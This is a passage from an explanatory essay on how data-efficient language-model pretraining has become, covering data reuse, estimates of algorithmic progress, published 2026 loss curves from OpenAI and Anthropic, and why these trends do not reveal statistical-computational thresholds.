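After further training on specific tasks, their molecule model did better on all eight benchmark tasks than a model trained on about 350 times more data. These savings are relative to each field's existing recipe, so they measure how wasteful that recipe was. They don't show how much data the best efficient method would need, which we would have to know to identify a gap.

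Satheesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gained almost as much from the first few repeated passes over web text as from new text, but little from later passes. The newer results suggest that this limit came partly from the training settings, especially weak weight decay. Reusing data also helps in the toy models, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps large models for the same reason. A simpler explanation is that a model doesn't learn everything it can from a piece of text in one pass.

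Developers of the largest language models seem to prefer more text to more passes over the same text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that dozens of passes over heavily filtered text give worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. They also write that frontier models use up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to keep the models small and cheap to run. At that upper limit, a run of 10²⁶ operations would read about 180 trillion tokens, ten times the earlier figure, so text would run out sooner. Developers use synthetic text to extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test how well it works.

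### How fast the methods are improving

If training were close to a fixed computational limit, improvements to training methods would be getting harder to find. Recent estimates suggest they aren't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Patel and Han tried to separate the sources of such gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative open model recipe and a representative public text collection, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly interacted, so together they cut the computation about 44-fold, nearly halving it each year.

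About two thirds of this improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from the training text. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about gaps, because a gap is defined for a given kind of data. Filtering out bad pages changes the learning problem and can lower both the statistical and computational thresholds, so it doesn't show that anyone has found a better algorithm for the original problem.

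Savings in computation are also ambiguous, because they can come from a smaller model, less training data or both. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic estimates operations as six times the parameters times the tokens. If the new model had the same number of parameters, it would have needed about 50 times fewer tokens. If parameters and tokens fell by the same factor, each would have fallen about sevenfold. If only the parameters fell, there would be no saving in data.

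### The loss curves of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published its internal record of pre-training progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity, or loss per token, of OpenAI's models after pre-training alone. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

Most of the fall in log-perplexity is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models were tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one.

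An acceleration like this is hard to explain by scale alone. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data or computation lowers the loss by less than the previous one, so the curve for a fixed training recipe flattens unless the budget grows extremely fast. Something else must have changed, but it need not have been a discovery. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. On this account, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up.

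The measurement might also be part of the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. But that change came long before the bend in 2026, so it can't easily explain the bend. The test set is also small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

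Evidence from a second company makes it less likely that a catch-up at OpenAI is the full explanation. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, the curve includes three unreleased models, and the newest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors. However, one model isn't enough to show a trend, and this one could have come from a larger run.

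### Why the trend doesn't locate a threshold

These gains are good evidence that training practice a few years ago was far from the best possible. They don't show how far today's practice is from a computational threshold, or whether such a threshold exists for text.

On the third Hermite polynomial, for example, a series of better recipes could cut the data requirement from a million examples to roughly a thousand, where progress would stop. Nobody could have told from the earlier improvements where it would stop, or whether the final barrier was the statistical or the computational threshold.

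To find a threshold, researchers would at least have to vary the amount of data while keeping the type of data the same. Published loss curves plot loss against the date, and they don't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of its quality or of computation.

Small experiments may also underestimate or overestimate how much a change would help a larger run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs and help more as the computation grows. The Slowrun uses 100 million tokens, and Q Labs says it is an open question how its methods scale. Patel and Han think that better text may matter less for larger models, which have room to absorb poor text without losing much.

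### What specialists still lack

Statisticians who work on gaps also see a distance between their theory and practice. Maleki and colleagues list deep learning among the open questions and write that researchers still know little about whether extra samples can make up for limited computation. That question matters in practice to anyone deciding whether to buy more data or more computing time.

Maleki and colleagues also point out that the usual definition of an easy problem is too broad for practice, because many polynomial-time algorithms are impossible to run at useful sizes. Sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family of algorithms that theorists use to study gaps, need memory that grows like n^D for n variables and degree D. They cite an estimate that a problem with 100 variables at degree 6 would take about a petabyte of memory. The researcher who made that estimate also had trouble running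 a problem with 16 variables at degree 4 on a university cluster.

A task can therefore be in the easy phase even though every algorithm anyone can run fails on it. For a practitioner, the gap that matters is between the statistical threshold and the amount of data at which a runnable method works. This practical gap is at least as wide as the theoretical gap and may be much wider.

The extra data that an efficient method needs can also have a benefit. For some problems with multi-way arrays of numbers, Maleki and colleagues report that the conditions that let an efficient algorithm succeed also make its errors follow a bell curve. Researchers can then attach valid margins of error to the estimates without further correction.

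So far, the theory has explained training practice more than it has changed it. The clearest practical gains here came from trial and error. Q Labs chose its optimiser by testing several, took its strong weight decay from earlier experiments and accepted whichever entries lowered the loss. Spectral initialisation and sparse-first curricula have some theoretical support, but most of the evidence for them comes from toy tasks. No published account of a large language model describes changing the training recipe because of a calculated threshold.

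Maleki and colleagues see one practical use for hardness results. If a proof shows that a class of methods fails on a problem, a practitioner can stop tuning those methods and look for a different kind. This advice is hard to apply to language models because the proofs concern random inputs with a known target.
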